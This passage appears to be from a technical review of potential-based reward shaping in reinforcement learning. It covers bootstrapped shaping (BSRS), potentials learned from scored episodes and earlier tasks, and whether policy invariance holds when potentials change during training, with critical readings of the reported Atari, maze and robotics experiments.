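The tabular experiment used a 7 × 7 grid with sparse rewards and γ = 0.8. Adamczyk and colleagues applied full updates until no entry changed by more than one millionth. Performance kept improving as η rose past its proven limit of 0.111. The best η was about three times that limit and cut the number of updates by roughly 20%. They report that the best η stayed at about the same multiple of the limit in other environments and with other discount factors. The agent in this test knows the environment's model and updates every state at once, so the saving is in computation. The experiment didn't test whether an agent that has to explore would need fewer steps in the environment.

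Adamczyk and colleagues added BSRS to a DQN and trained it on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each, with five random seeds per setting. Shaping raised the median score across games from 45% to 60%, on a scale where 100% is human performance. The agents with shaping were well ahead after about 1.5 million steps, and several values of η gave a lasting improvement. Performance fell for η above 2, and negative values did worse than even η = 10.

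Adamczyk and colleagues also report that, in individual games, shaping improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games, including 5 where it more than doubled the score, and lowered it in 6. These figures are too favourable because they picked the best of six non-zero values of η separately for each game, using the same runs that they then compared with the baseline. If all seven settings, including η = 0, were equally good and only luck separated them, the unshaped agent would come first in about one game in seven, or 5.7 of the 40, which is close to the 6 in which shaping lowered the score. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the larger gains, but with five seeds per setting it could still have contributed a lot. The median is better evidence, since it appears to use one η for all games.

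Tuning also takes a lot of compute. The full set of Atari runs took around 1,600 GPU-days, most of them spent trying different values of η. With BSRS, a designer no longer has to invent a potential but must find a good η, and the theory helps little with that at γ = 0.99.

For tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the torque of a motor, the learner can't easily compute the maximum over all actions. Adamczyk and colleagues therefore used the value of the action that the learner's policy proposes. They added this version to TD3, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network alongside a value network. Averaged over 20 runs, it improved results on a pendulum swing-up task, and a wide range of large η values worked well. The gain on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, was small enough to be noise. They found no significant improvement on Humanoid, which has many more joints.

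### What the potential adds

The learner's ordinary target already contains V(s′). A potential made from V adds the same number again, so BSRS can't make the learner's estimates reflect a reward any sooner. In the corridor, the goal's value still spreads back one cell per run. On the second run, the agent gets a shaping reward for entering s2, but ordinary Q-learning would also have raised the entry for that step at the same moment.

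What changes is the size of the corrections. Adamczyk and colleagues work this out first for a learner that estimates only state values, using the temporal-difference update. With BSRS, its correction is proportional to

r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − (1 + η)V(s) = (1 + η)[ r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

The right-hand side is an unshaped correction for a task whose rewards have all been divided by 1 + η, made with a learning rate 1 + η times as large. In the one-step task, with η = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update was Q ← 0.7Q + 0.1. An unshaped learner with a learning rate of 0.3 and a reward of 1/3 makes exactly the same update. Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't affect which policy is best, and in a table that starts at zero it only changes the units. For this kind of learner, then, BSRS has no effect beyond that of a higher learning rate.

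With full updates, BSRS is also equivalent to an older method, relaxed value iteration, which multiplies each full correction to the value estimates by a step size. If we rescale the BSRS values to U = (1 + η)V, the update becomes relaxed value iteration with step size 1 + η. *A First-Order Approach To Accelerated Value Iteration* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2019) traces the idea to papers from the 1970s and proves convergence for step sizes between 0 and 2/(1 + γ). This corresponds to the range that Adamczyk and colleagues found for η. Goyal and Grand-Clement's bound on the error per update is smallest at a step size of 1, where η is 0, so the convergence proof for BSRS gives no reason to expect it to be faster than ordinary learning.

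Longer steps can be provably faster in some environments. *Successive Over Relaxation Q-Learning* (2019) applies the same idea to learning from samples, with a parameter w that corresponds to 1 + η. *Double Successive Over-Relaxation Q-Learning with an Extension to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates a known result that, for a suitable w, each full update shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − w + wγ, which is better than the usual γ. The range of suitable w depends on how likely the agent is to stay in its current state. If every action leaves the agent in place at least half the time and γ is 0.8, w can be as high as 1.67. The factor is then 0.67, and reducing an error a millionfold takes about 34 full updates instead of 62. If some action always moves the agent to another state, this result guarantees no speed-up. Choosing w this way also requires the transition probabilities, which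 a model-free learner doesn't have.

### Wider gaps between actions

For a learner that stores a value for each action, BSRS does more than lengthen the step. Adamczyk and colleagues rewrite its correction to Q(s, a) as 1 + η times

r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) + [η/(1 + η)] [Q(s, a) − V(s)].

The last term contains the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for the action with the highest Q-value and negative for the others. For a positive η, the term therefore lowers the values of actions that already look worse. In the corridor, dividing the rewards by 3 would by itself shrink the gap between the two actions in s1 from 0.171 to 0.057. The advantage term restores the gap to 0.171.

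Adamczyk and colleagues describe the effect as regularisation of the advantage. Regularisation usually means penalising large values, but in their derivation the term favours large advantages when η is positive and penalises them only when η is between −1 and 0.

The rewritten update is advantage learning, an algorithm Baird proposed in the 1990s. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) studies a version that subtracts a fraction of V(s) − Q(s, a) from the usual target. BSRS corresponds to a fraction of η/(1 + η), or two thirds at η = 2. The paper proves that for any fraction from 0 up to but not including 1, full updates lead to the correct value for the best action and keep the values of worse actions below it. The proof doesn't require a contraction, and for BSRS it covers every η ≥ 0, provided that the learner has an exact table and updates all entries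 together with a learning rate of 1/(1 + η). This range is much wider than the original theorem allows and includes the values that worked on Atari, but a neural network trained on samples doesn't meet the proof's conditions.

Bellemare and colleagues wanted wider gaps because estimates contain errors. If two actions differ by 0.171 and the better one is worth 0.9, a 20% error in that value is enough to reverse their order. With BSRS at η = 2, the better action is worth only 0.3 in the table, so a 20% error is 0.06, which is too small to reverse the order. This helps if a network's errors are roughly proportional to the size of its values, which seems plausible but need not hold.

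Some evidence suggests that the gaps matter in practice. On Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle task, Bellemare and colleagues found that ordinary value iteration on a coarse grid at first produced policies that circled the goal forever, while a closely related gap-widening update soon produced successful rides. They also tested a DQN with advantage learning on 60 Atari games, where it did significantly better than a plain DQN in 37 and significantly worse in one. They had tuned the fraction on only five of those games, so this result is less prone to selection bias than the game-by-game figures for BSRS.

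Wider gaps may therefore well account for much of BSRS's results on Atari. Adamczyk and colleagues did not compare it with advantage learning, or with a DQN that had three times the learning rate and a third of the reward. The second comparison would matter less if the optimiser adapts its step size, as many do, because such an optimiser largely cancels a constant factor in the correction. Without the comparison with advantage learning, it is hard to tell whether treating the method as reward shaping offers more than a new way to derive an existing algorithm.

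### Which network supplies the potential

A DQN keeps two sets of Q-values. The online network changes at every training step, and the target network is an older copy of it, refreshed every 1,000 steps in these experiments. The ordinary part of the training target uses the older copy because a slowly changing target makes training more stable. A slowly changing potential should have the same effect, and Bahrpeyma suggests computing the potential from the target network and limiting how often it changes.

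Adamczyk and colleagues found the reverse. Taking the potential from the online network improved performance drastically, and shaping helped only in that version. They did not explain why, but the one-step task suggests a reason. If the potential stays frozen at ηQ_old while the network trains, then given enough time, Q reaches 1 − ηQ_old before the potential changes again. That is a full update, which diverges for η above 1. If the potential follows the network at every small step, the learner behaves like the one with a learning rate of 0.1. A real network may not reach its target within 1,000 steps, so freezing the potential would not necessarily make training diverge, but it would still bring training closer to the unstable case.

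The online potential might also help by bringing the current network's estimates into the target, since a plain DQN's target network stays fixed until the next refresh. The potential would then contain information that the rest of the target lacks. Refreshing a plain DQN's target network more often could test this.

Bahrpeyma classes BSRS among the methods that preserve the optimal policy exactly, but cautions that its tabular proofs don't establish what happens with neural networks and a replay buffer. The conflict over the target network is an example, because when Adamczyk and colleagues tried a precaution that sounds sensible for a changing reward, it removed the method's benefit.

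### Later work

Papers that have since cited BSRS have not settled why it works. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) mention that it helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. Their own experiments used fixed potentials based on distance, but one of their results also applies to BSRS. It concerns agents with a separate policy and a value network called the critic, where the temporal-difference error is used to train the policy to favor actions that turned out better than expected. If the critic has learned V − Φ, this error is the same as it would be without shaping. The exact result requires a potential of zero in terminal states and rewards that are not rescaled. In BSRS the learned value settles at V\*/(1 + η), which equals V\* − Φ∞. Once learning has settled, the shaping reward no longer affects the error used to train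 such a policy, so any advantage must come earlier in training.

*ViVa* (2025) reports a test of a potential that did contain information the learner lacked. The potential came from a value function trained beforehand on a dataset of movements through AntMaze, a set of mazes for a simulated four-legged robot. The potential-based version produced the same results as adding the value directly to the reward, except that returns varied more. This was only one brief test, and the value function stayed fixed while the agent learned, but it suggests that outside information in the potential is not always enough to improve on a simpler bonus.

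*Enhancing Adversarial Policy Learning via Value-Based Reward Shaping* (2026) cites BSRS but does not use the potential-based form. It replaces the reward with a weighted average of the original reward and the current value estimate V(s), and reports better performance than with the original reward in a simulated duel between two agents. An agent can collect V(s) on every step it spends in a state with a high value estimate, and nothing is subtracted when it leaves. The paper acknowledges that this is not policy-invariant. It also gives the value estimate less weight when the critic's recent errors are large. BSRS, by contrast, keeps η constant throughout training, even at the start, when the estimates are mostly noise. Adamczyk and colleagues propose learning a schedule for η, or letting it differ between states, as future work.

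## Learning the potential from scored episodes and earlier tasks

A potential copied from the learner's own value estimate can't propagate reward information any faster than the estimate does. A potential learned from an episode's total score can, because the score applies at once to every state the agent visited. In the corridor of a hundred cells, one successful run would be enough to mark every cell. An agent that has solved similar tasks can do better still by starting its first episode with a potential learned from them.

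### Comparing good episodes with bad ones

Chen and Schomaker (2025), in *APF+*, give a state a high potential if it turns up more often in good episodes than in bad ones. They call this an adaptive potential function, or APF, and first published it with two co-authors in 2021. (Other methods use ranked episodes to fit a reward directly, without the potential form.)

The agent stores the states of each episode together with its total undiscounted reward. It labels the best 20% of episodes good and the rest bad. After every new episode, it draws equal numbers of good and bad ones at random and counts how often each state s occurs in the two samples. If these counts are N_g and N_b, the training target for the state is

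P(s) = (N_g − N_b) / (N_g + N_b).

A neural network learns to predict P(s), and its output is the potential. The target is 1 for a state that occurs only in good episodes, −1 for one that occurs only in bad episodes, and 0 for one that is equally common in both. The network also gives a potential for states outside the sample.

This target stays between −1 and 1 however large the rewards are, and it need not rise as the agent nears a goal, so it is not an estimate of V\*. If the agent reaches the last ten states before the goal only in good episodes, all ten have a target of 1. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward between those states is only −0.01 per step. The useful guidance comes earlier, where good and bad episodes diverge.

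Each visit to a state counts separately, so the length of an episode also affects the potential. In a maze, a lost agent may pass the same spot many times in one failed episode, which lowers that spot's potential. In a game that rewards survival, long episodes score well, and states that recur throughout play get a high potential for that reason alone.

In the 2021 tests, APF improved the learners it was added to on a six-room maze, two standard control problems and the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The 2025 version, APF+, extends the method to 20 Atari games. The exact same frame rarely repeats, so an encoder first compresses each frame to 260 numbers. One of the encoder's two networks learns to reconstruct the typical picture, which is mostly background, and the other reconstructs what the first missed, such as the player and the ghosts. Chen and Schomaker trained the encoder separately for each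 game on 30,000 frames from random play.

The potential network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. If a compressed frame occurs only once, its target is 1 or −1, but the network can still learn something useful because minimising squared error pushes its output towards the average target of similar frames.

The baseline was a dueling DQN, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantages of the actions. Chen and Schomaker trained it with and without APF+ for 30 million frames, five times per game, and tested for differences in reward in each third of training.

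| Training period | Games where APF+ did better | No significant difference | Games where APF+ did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 million frames | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Second 10 million | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Last 10 million | 14 | 3 | 3 |

They attribute the weaker start to the small number of episodes available for learning the potential. By the end, APF+ was ahead in games such as Breakout and Space Invaders and behind in Berzerk, Frostbite and Private Eye. It had led in Berzerk and Frostbite in both earlier periods, so a potential that helps at first may hinder learning later. With five runs per game, this reversal could also be due to chance.

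The size of the gains is hard to judge because the paper gives learning curves and significance tests but no table of scores. The p-values for single games also look far too small. The one for Venture is below 10⁻²⁷⁰, which five runs per learner could hardly produce unless the test treated many episodes from the same run as independent.

The number of games won is better evidence, although its p-value needs correcting. Chen and Schomaker report 0.021 for 14 wins in 20 games, but that is the probability of 15 or more wins if every game were a coin toss. The probability of 14 or more is 0.058. A standard sign test would leave out the three ties and give 0.013 for 14 wins and 3 losses, so an improvement across these games is still likely.

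The choice of encoder matters, since with ST-DIM, an existing encoder, APF did better than the baseline in 11 games and worse in 8. The 20 games exclude Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, in which every method failed. Rewards in those games are so rare that most episodes score about the same, leaving little basis for ranking them.

Chen, Schomaker and Cruz (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Continuous Robotic Reaching Tasks*, used APF to train a simulated robot arm to reach a target. They counted visits to 10-centimetre cubes of space and labelled half of the episodes good. Successful runs reached the same best score with and without shaping, but 6 of 20 runs failed without it and 2 of 20 failed with it. If both learners were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four. The trained policy also reached the target on the real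 robot, in five steps.

Chen and colleagues' shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the factor γ, although the learner discounts by 0.99. The agent therefore gets up to 0.01 extra per step for staying where the potential is high, so the shaping is not exactly potential-based. This probably made little difference here, because every step short of the target carried a penalty of at least 0.5. They were more concerned that using the potential too early could trap the agent in a mediocre policy, since the potential reflects only the episodes the agent has already had.

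### Using the score so far

Badnava and Mozayani (2019), in *A new Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning Agent*, compute the potential from episode scores without training a network. On a step that brings a reward, their formula simplifies to

Φ = (score so far − worst episode score) / (best episode score − worst episode score),

where the best and worst scores come from all episodes up to that point. On a step without a reward, Φ is 0.

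If the worst score is 0 and the best is 10, the state from which the agent scores its fourth point gets a potential of 0.4. The agent receives 0.4γ for arriving in that state, then loses 0.4 on the step that scores the point. The hint therefore comes one step before the reward, and the shaping reward is zero during long stretches in which nothing happens.

Badnava and Mozayani argue instead that their potential penalises every step without progress. They derive this by applying the formula for rewarded steps to steps without reward, but their definition sets the potential to 0 for those steps.

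They report a better learning curve in Breakout, little improvement in Pong, and a better average for an agent that learned both games together. They do not say how many runs these curves represent, so the evidence is weaker than for APF+.

### Credit for being in a good episode

Both methods base a state's potential partly on rewards the agent received before reaching that state. A state can therefore have a high potential even if it did not help the agent obtain reward.

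Suppose a building contains a chest worth 10 points. The agent can leave through an empty east room or through a west room with a coin worth 1 point. The chest is near the east room, so an agent that has opened it usually leaves that way. The agent opens the chest in 10 of 20 episodes, and those 10 form the good half.

| Room | Good episodes | Bad episodes | APF target | Reward still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
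| East | 9 | 2 | (9 − 2)/11 = 0.64 | 0 |
| West | 1 | 8 | (1 − 8)/9 = −0.78 | 1 |

The east room's potential is higher by 1.41, although the west room is worth 1 more. Collecting more episodes would not correct this error unless the agent changed its behaviour. A temporal-difference estimate would not have this error, because it includes only the rewards that follow a state.

The problem arises partly because the potential depends only on the room. If the state also recorded whether the chest was open, both rooms would have a target of 1 after the agent had opened it. The false preference would disappear, but the potential would still not guide the agent to the coin. Badnava and Mozayani's formula has a similar fault. With a best score of 11 and a worst of 0, taking the coin gives a potential of 1 if the agent has already opened the chest and 0.09 if it has not.

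Chance can have the same effect early in training. A harmless state that the agent has visited only twice, both times in bad episodes, gets a target of −1. If the agent then avoids the state, no new visits correct the target. With a fixed potential, the agent would get the penalty back on leaving the state, but it can learn this only by entering.

APF+'s potential on Atari may partly reflect the score, since the game displays it on the screen and a high score is a sign of a good episode. In one comparison, Chen and Schomaker replaced the encoder with values read from the game's memory, and in 9 of the 20 games the values they selected included the score. A potential based on the score gives extra reward for points the agent has just earned but doesn't guide the agent to the next ones.

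### Predicting value from shared features

A robot that has searched one building for a heat source can use what it learned about temperature in another building, where a high reading still means the source is near. It can't reuse the values it learned, because they belong to positions on the first building's map. *Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2005), a technical report that led to a 2006 conference paper, uses this kind of transferable knowledge to learn a potential.

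The agent solves each training task with an ordinary value table. It then pairs each state's learned value with the sensor readings there and fits a function that predicts value from readings. In the next task, it starts a new table and, when it first meets a state, enters the predicted value instead of a default. By Wiewiora's equivalence, it could instead use the prediction as a potential. If the predictor doesn't change during the new task, that potential is fixed and the 1999 theorem applies in full.

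Konidaris and Barto tested this on a task in which the agent moves and turns a rod among obstacles until its tip touches a target. Five beacons emitted signals that grew weaker with distance. One beacon stood at the target and the others at random places, so the agent had to learn which signal mattered. They trained the agent in worlds of 10 × 10 or 15 × 15 squares, then froze the predictor and tested the agent in a 40 × 40 world.

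An untrained agent took roughly 100,000 steps to reach the target for the first time. Training in a single world reduced this significantly, and further training reduced it more. Konidaris and Barto also tried placing three of the beacons around the target instead of one on top of it. The agents did even better with this pattern, although it had been expected to be harder to learn, apparently because three useful signals gave more information about the target's position than one. A linear predictor worked about as well as a quadratic one, so even a crude prediction was useful.

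The benefit was largest in the first few episodes. Over many episodes in the large world, agents with the predictor settled on a good route slightly later than an agent whose table started at 0, and at about the same time as one whose table started at 500. Konidaris and Barto suggest that some predictions were too high and that the agents had to unlearn them. They also note that starting at 0 suited this task because low starting values discourage long exploration and the moves had no randomness.

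### A potential for a family of tasks

Zou and colleagues try to learn V\* directly, since they had shown it to be the ideal potential for a single task. Their method requires the tasks to share a state space, but their actions can differ. Its network outputs a value V for each state and an advantage A for each action, and V serves as the potential.

In each round of preparation, called meta-training, the method samples several tasks and collects experience in each. For every task, it copies a shared network and improves the copy with one step of Q-learning. It then moves the shared network towards the improved copies. The goal is a network that already gives reasonable values in a new task and needs few updates to give good ones.

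Each task has its own V\*, so the shared potential can only be a compromise wherever the state doesn't show which task the agent is in. For example, a corridor of five cells might have a goal worth 1 just beyond the left end in half the tasks and just beyond the right end in the other half. With γ = 0.9, each end cell is worth 1 in one task and about 0.66 in the other, averaging 0.83, while the middle cell is worth 0.81 in both. The averaged potential is nearly flat and gives almost no guidance about which way to go.

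Zou and colleagues' maze experiments avoid this problem, because the state includes a map showing the goal. In their other test, CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The pole's length varies between tasks and isn't included in the state, but an upright pole is a good sign whatever its length.

On 40 new CartPole tasks, an agent that kept adapting the potential reached the maximum score after 4 updates. An agent that started from the same network but adapted it by an existing method without shaping needed 8. Because both agents started with the same trained network, the comparison isolates the benefit of shaping. Zou and colleagues also froze the potential and used it to train new networks from scratch. These learned faster than unshaped ones on CartPole and on mazes with and without obstacles. The potential also helped a learner that could vary the force on the cart continuously,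 although meta-training had used only two fixed forces.

None of these comparisons includes the meta-training done beforehand. For CartPole, it took 500 rounds with 10 sampled tasks in each. That is a lot of training to save a few updates on one new task, but it could be worthwhile for someone with many similar tasks to solve.

An evolutionary search can also find a potential without estimating V\*. Agents train with different candidate potentials, and the most successful candidates are used to create the next round. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, evolved potentials together with the learning rate, the discount factor and the amount of randomness in the agent's choices. They tested this on Mountain Car and transferred potentials and settings from simulation to a real foraging robot.

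Evolving the discount factor γ can change which policy is best, and a potential can't fix that. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 discounted over two steps is worth 0.81, more than the 0.70 for a reward of 2 discounted over ten. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.98 and 1.81, so the larger reward is better. The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed γ, so it doesn't cover a search that changes γ.

### When the new task is different

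Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, require two things for reusing a value predictor: the tasks must share features that keep their meaning, and reward must have the same relationship to what the agent senses in each task. A robot trained to find heat meets the first condition but not the second if its new task is to find the coldest room. Its thermometer readings still mean the same thing, but the predictor gives the highest potential to the hottest rooms.

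A frozen potential would not change the best policy even then. Konidaris and Barto acknowledge that unfortunate training tasks could make an agent do worse than an unshaped one, but they don't expect it to do much worse. Wiewiora's result gives reason to doubt this, since predictions that are far too low around the new goal could keep the agent from finding it for a very long time.

The experiments don't show how serious this problem is. Konidaris and Barto's large test world had the same kind of beacons and target as the training worlds, and Zou and colleagues drew their new poles and mazes from the same range as the old ones. Changing the available forces in CartPole did change the task, but it left the meaning of the states and the reward unchanged.

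Continuing to learn the potential in the new task could correct a bad start. Zou and colleagues' adaptive version does this by training the advantages on shaped rewards, with the current V as the potential. The correction to A(s, a) is then proportional to

[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] + γ max A(s′, ·) − A(s, a).

If Q = V + A, this equals r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a), the ordinary Q-learning correction for the task reward. A separate update adjusts V until the best action in each state has an advantage of zero. The two terms in V combine with A this way only because the learner recalculates the shaping reward from the current V at every update.

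## Whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes

Most of the learned potentials described so far change while the agent is learning, but the 1999 theorem assumes a fixed one. Laud (2004) gave an early answer to this problem in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, which proposed learning potentials for subgoals. When the agent reaches a subgoal, a rule supplied by the designer determines whether the path there was progress or a setback, and the algorithm adjusts the subgoal's potential to match. Laud argued that if the potential converges, the agent will converge to an optimal solution. Once the potential has converged, the agent is learning with a fixed potential, so what happened earlier does no lasting harm. He warned that if the shaping function keeps changing, "the shaped MDP is not defined" and the agent may not find a good solution.

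Devlin and Kudenko doubted that the potential had to stabilise. In earlier work that built potentials from plans, the agent learned an optimal policy even though nothing guaranteed that the potential would stabilise. They set out to prove why this was possible.

### The sum with a moving potential

They add the time to the potential and define the shaping reward as

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

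where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ is the time at which it arrived in s′. The program looks up a state's potential once, on arrival. It credits that number immediately and charges the same number when the agent leaves, even if the potential has changed in the meantime. This is matched timing, and it only requires the program to remember one number from each step to the next.

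The discounted shaping rewards along a run are now

[γΦ(s₁, t₁) − Φ(s₀, t₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂, t₂) − Φ(s₁, t₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃, t₃) − Φ(s₂, t₂)] + …

The terms cancel exactly as they do for a fixed potential, and after T steps γᵀΦ(s_T, t_T) − Φ(s₀, t₀) remains.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and suppose the agent walks down the three-cell corridor while the potentials change. It looks up 0.2 for s0, 0.5 for s1, 0.1 for s2 and 0 for the goal. The shaping rewards are 0.25, −0.41 and −0.1, and their discounted sum is 0.25 − 0.369 − 0.081 = −0.2, which is −Φ(s0, t₀). If the agent had gone back to s1 and found a different potential there, that potential would have cancelled too.

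As with a fixed potential, shaping subtracts the same amount from the optimal value of every action in state s. At time t, the optimal value of action a becomes Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, t), so shaping does not change which action is best.

The proof leaves some conditions implicit, and Bahrpeyma adds several of them when he restates the theorem. In a task that never ends, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T, t_T) must shrink to zero, so the potentials must stay within fixed bounds over all states and all times. Suppose one state's potential starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1/γ on every step, while all other states have potential 0. An agent that stays there gets a total shaping reward of 0, and one that leaves at once gets −1. Staying therefore looks better by 1, although the timing is matched throughout. Learned potentials can grow like this. Laud warned that his would diverge if a path could lead from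 a subgoal back to itself and count as progress each time.

In a task that ends, the leftover term depends on where and when the agent finishes. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adds the usual remedy of giving every final state a potential of zero. The program must also fix the amount it will subtract before the agent chooses its next action, so that the amount is the same for every action.

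### Why a starting table no longer does the same job

With a fixed potential, Wiewiora's equivalence lets a designer put Φ in the starting Q-table instead of the reward. Devlin and Kudenko show that this fails once the potential changes. They compare a shaped learner with an unshaped one whose table starts at the initial potentials. The two match until the agent enters a state s′ whose potential has changed. The shaped learner then uses the new number and the other learner still relies on the old one, so their entries for the action just taken move apart by

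αγ[Φ(s′, t′) − Φ(s′, t₀)],

where t₀ is the time before learning began. If the potential has risen from 0.2 to 0.7, with a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the difference is 0.045. The other actions in s don't get this increase, so it can change which action looks best.

No choice of starting table can prevent this, because the designer would have to know the later changes in advance. Resetting the table whenever the potential changes would throw away what the agent has learned. Devlin and Kudenko see an advantage here, because a changing potential can keep redirecting the agent's exploration with information that arrives during training. They expect the difference in behaviour to be temporary for an agent learning alone, because both learners should end up with an optimal policy. The telescoping sum does not establish this, because whether the learners reach an optimal policy depends on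 the learning algorithm.

### Random potentials in a maze and a two-agent game

Devlin and Kudenko first tested agents in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1 and the goal gave 100. One group of agents received a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time they entered a state. Another received a new random potential between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Neither potential converged. Devlin and Kudenko trained each kind of agent for 1,000 episodes and repeated the experiment 100 times.

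All the agents learned the 41-step route, including those with random potentials and an unshaped group. This refutes the idea that an agent can never converge before its potential does. The agents with random potentials took longer, as we should expect. They had to detect a penalty of 1 per step under much larger noise, since the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 50 has a standard deviation of about 20.

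The test is less demanding than "never settles" suggests, because each state's average potential stayed constant. It was 25 everywhere for the first group and about half the distance to the goal for the second. The program drew the potential before the agent chose an action, so over many visits roughly the same average amount was subtracted from the reward for each action. For a learner that averages its experience, this is close to a fixed potential with noise added. A learned potential usually drifts as the agent improves, and the maze experiment did not test that.

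The second test was a game for two agents that learn at the same time. The first agent decides whether they take a safe branch worth 5 or a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Taking the risky branch and reliably matching is another, but reliably failing to match is not, because the first agent could do better by switching to the safe branch.

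When several agents learn together, potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria, and Devlin and Kudenko prove that this remains true for changing potentials with matched timing. In their 100 repetitions, unshaped agents learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials learned it more often, even when the potentials favoured the outcome worth −10, and never settled on that outcome.

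Shaping can therefore change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin explains that each agent's environment includes the other agent, whose behaviour changes as it learns, so Q-learning's usual convergence guarantee doesn't apply. A change in one agent's exploration can send both towards a different equilibrium. His results with fixed potentials show that the effect is hard to predict. Agents encouraged not to match did better on average than agents encouraged to match, because the misleading potential led them into the risky branch, where they found the reward of 10. A potential that favoured the safe branch made agents choose it every time, and their average return fell.

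### When the charge differs from the credit

Without matched timing, an agent can gain reward just by being in a state when the state's potential changes. Suppose the agent arrives in a state with potential 1, and the potential drops to 0.6 before it leaves. With γ = 0.9, the shaping term adds 0.9 on arrival. It subtracts 0.6 one step later, which discounts to 0.54, so the agent gains a net 0.36. If visiting the state reduces task reward by 0.2, the detour still raises the agent's total return by 0.16. In general, if the potential is c on arrival and d on departure, the net gain is γ(c − d), measured at the time of arrival. If the potential rises during the visit, the agent loses reward instead.

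Fading out the shaping can cause the same problem. Bahrpeyma points out that multiplying the whole shaping reward by a changing weight w does not preserve invariance. If the weight drops from 1 to 0 while the agent is in a state with potential 1, the agent has already received 0.9 and never receives the negative shaping reward that would offset it. The weight has to be part of the potential, which makes the shaping reward γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w is the weight on arrival in s and w′ is the weight on arrival in s′. Switching the shaping off between episodes also preserves invariance if final states have potential zero.

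SARSA-RS breaks matched timing too, although Devlin and Kudenko list it among the methods their proof justifies. When the agent leaves a coarse cell, Grześ and Kudenko's published algorithm updates the cell's value and then uses the new value in the shaping reward. The shaping reward therefore adds the old value on arrival and subtracts the new one on departure. Neither paper discusses this, but the amount that fails to cancel follows from the order of the steps.

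Each time the agent leaves a cell, it loses extra reward equal to any upward revision of the cell's value, or gains reward if the value was revised down. In the earlier example with cells A and B, the agent lost 0.1 when it left B on its first success, so a goal worth 1 brought only 0.9. As the values settle, the revisions shrink along the routes the agent usually takes, and these losses and gains shrink with them. They do not disappear on other routes, because Grześ and Kudenko kept the coarse learning rate α_v at 0.1, so an unusual outcome would still cause a revision late in training.

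These leaks are less harmful than they look because they partly cancel along a run. If B has a high value, moving there raises the value of A, so the agent loses more shaping reward on leaving A than it gained on entering. If B then leads to nothing of value, B's value falls, and the agent loses less on leaving B than it gained on entering. The cancellation is exact if the agent spends the same number of steps in every cell. The remaining effect is that each reward counted by the coarse learner is worth 10% less than it should be when the agent compares two routes.

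If the leak reduced all rewards by the same proportion, the best policy would stay the same. But in the Mountain Car experiment the coarse learner ignored the penalty for reaching the top on the left, so the right counts as 0.9 and the left as −1. A manoeuvre that ends on the right 51% of the time and on the left 49% has an expected task reward of 0.02, but the leak turns this into about −0.03 (ignoring discounting). A policy that never reached either top would look better. This distortion matters only when the choice is close, and it is easy to fix. Computing the shaping reward before revising the cell's value would make credits and charges match throughout Mountain Car, where rewards come only at the end of a run.

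### Moves of the agent and updates of the learner

Bahrpeyma distinguishes the number of moves the agent has made from the number of times the potential has been revised. The two counts need not advance together. If the potential changes only between episodes, matched timing holds automatically within each episode. If it changes during an episode, the program has to store the number it credited when the agent arrived in a state. Looking up the latest potential for both states on every move causes leaks whenever a revision falls between arrival and departure, even though it may seem more accurate.

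BSRS computes both potentials from the current value estimates at each update. For a tabular agent that learns after every move, this still almost always gives matched timing. The update after a move from s to s′ changes only an entry for s, so the value of s′ is the same when the agent leaves as when it arrived. The exception is a move that keeps the agent in the same state, such as walking into a wall, because the update then changes the value of the state it has yet to leave. In a neural network, one update can change the values of all states, so a leak is possible on every move.

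The convergence proof for BSRS involves no moves because it updates the whole table at once. Within each update, both potentials come from the same version of the table, so the learner faces a task with a properly shaped reward. The next update uses a different version and therefore a different reward. Each of these tasks has the right optimal policy, but a learner passing from one to the next might not reach it, which is why BSRS needed a convergence proof. Training on stored transitions raises a similar problem because the learner no longer processes a run in order.

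### Potentials that depend on the learner

Researchers disagree about how much the 2012 theorem allows. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites it to argue that a learned potential can keep improving throughout training without biasing the learner towards suboptimal policies. Bahrpeyma argues that when a potential depends on the learner's value estimates, its policy or its stored experience, the guarantee applies only to a much larger problem whose states include all of those quantities. He writes that invariance in the original problem "does not follow and should not be claimed".

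This is harder to reconcile with his own classification, which puts SARSA-RS, like BSRS, in the top class for preserving the optimal policy, although both take their potentials from value estimates. He explains that the class describes the form of the shaping reward and doesn't guarantee that the learner will converge.

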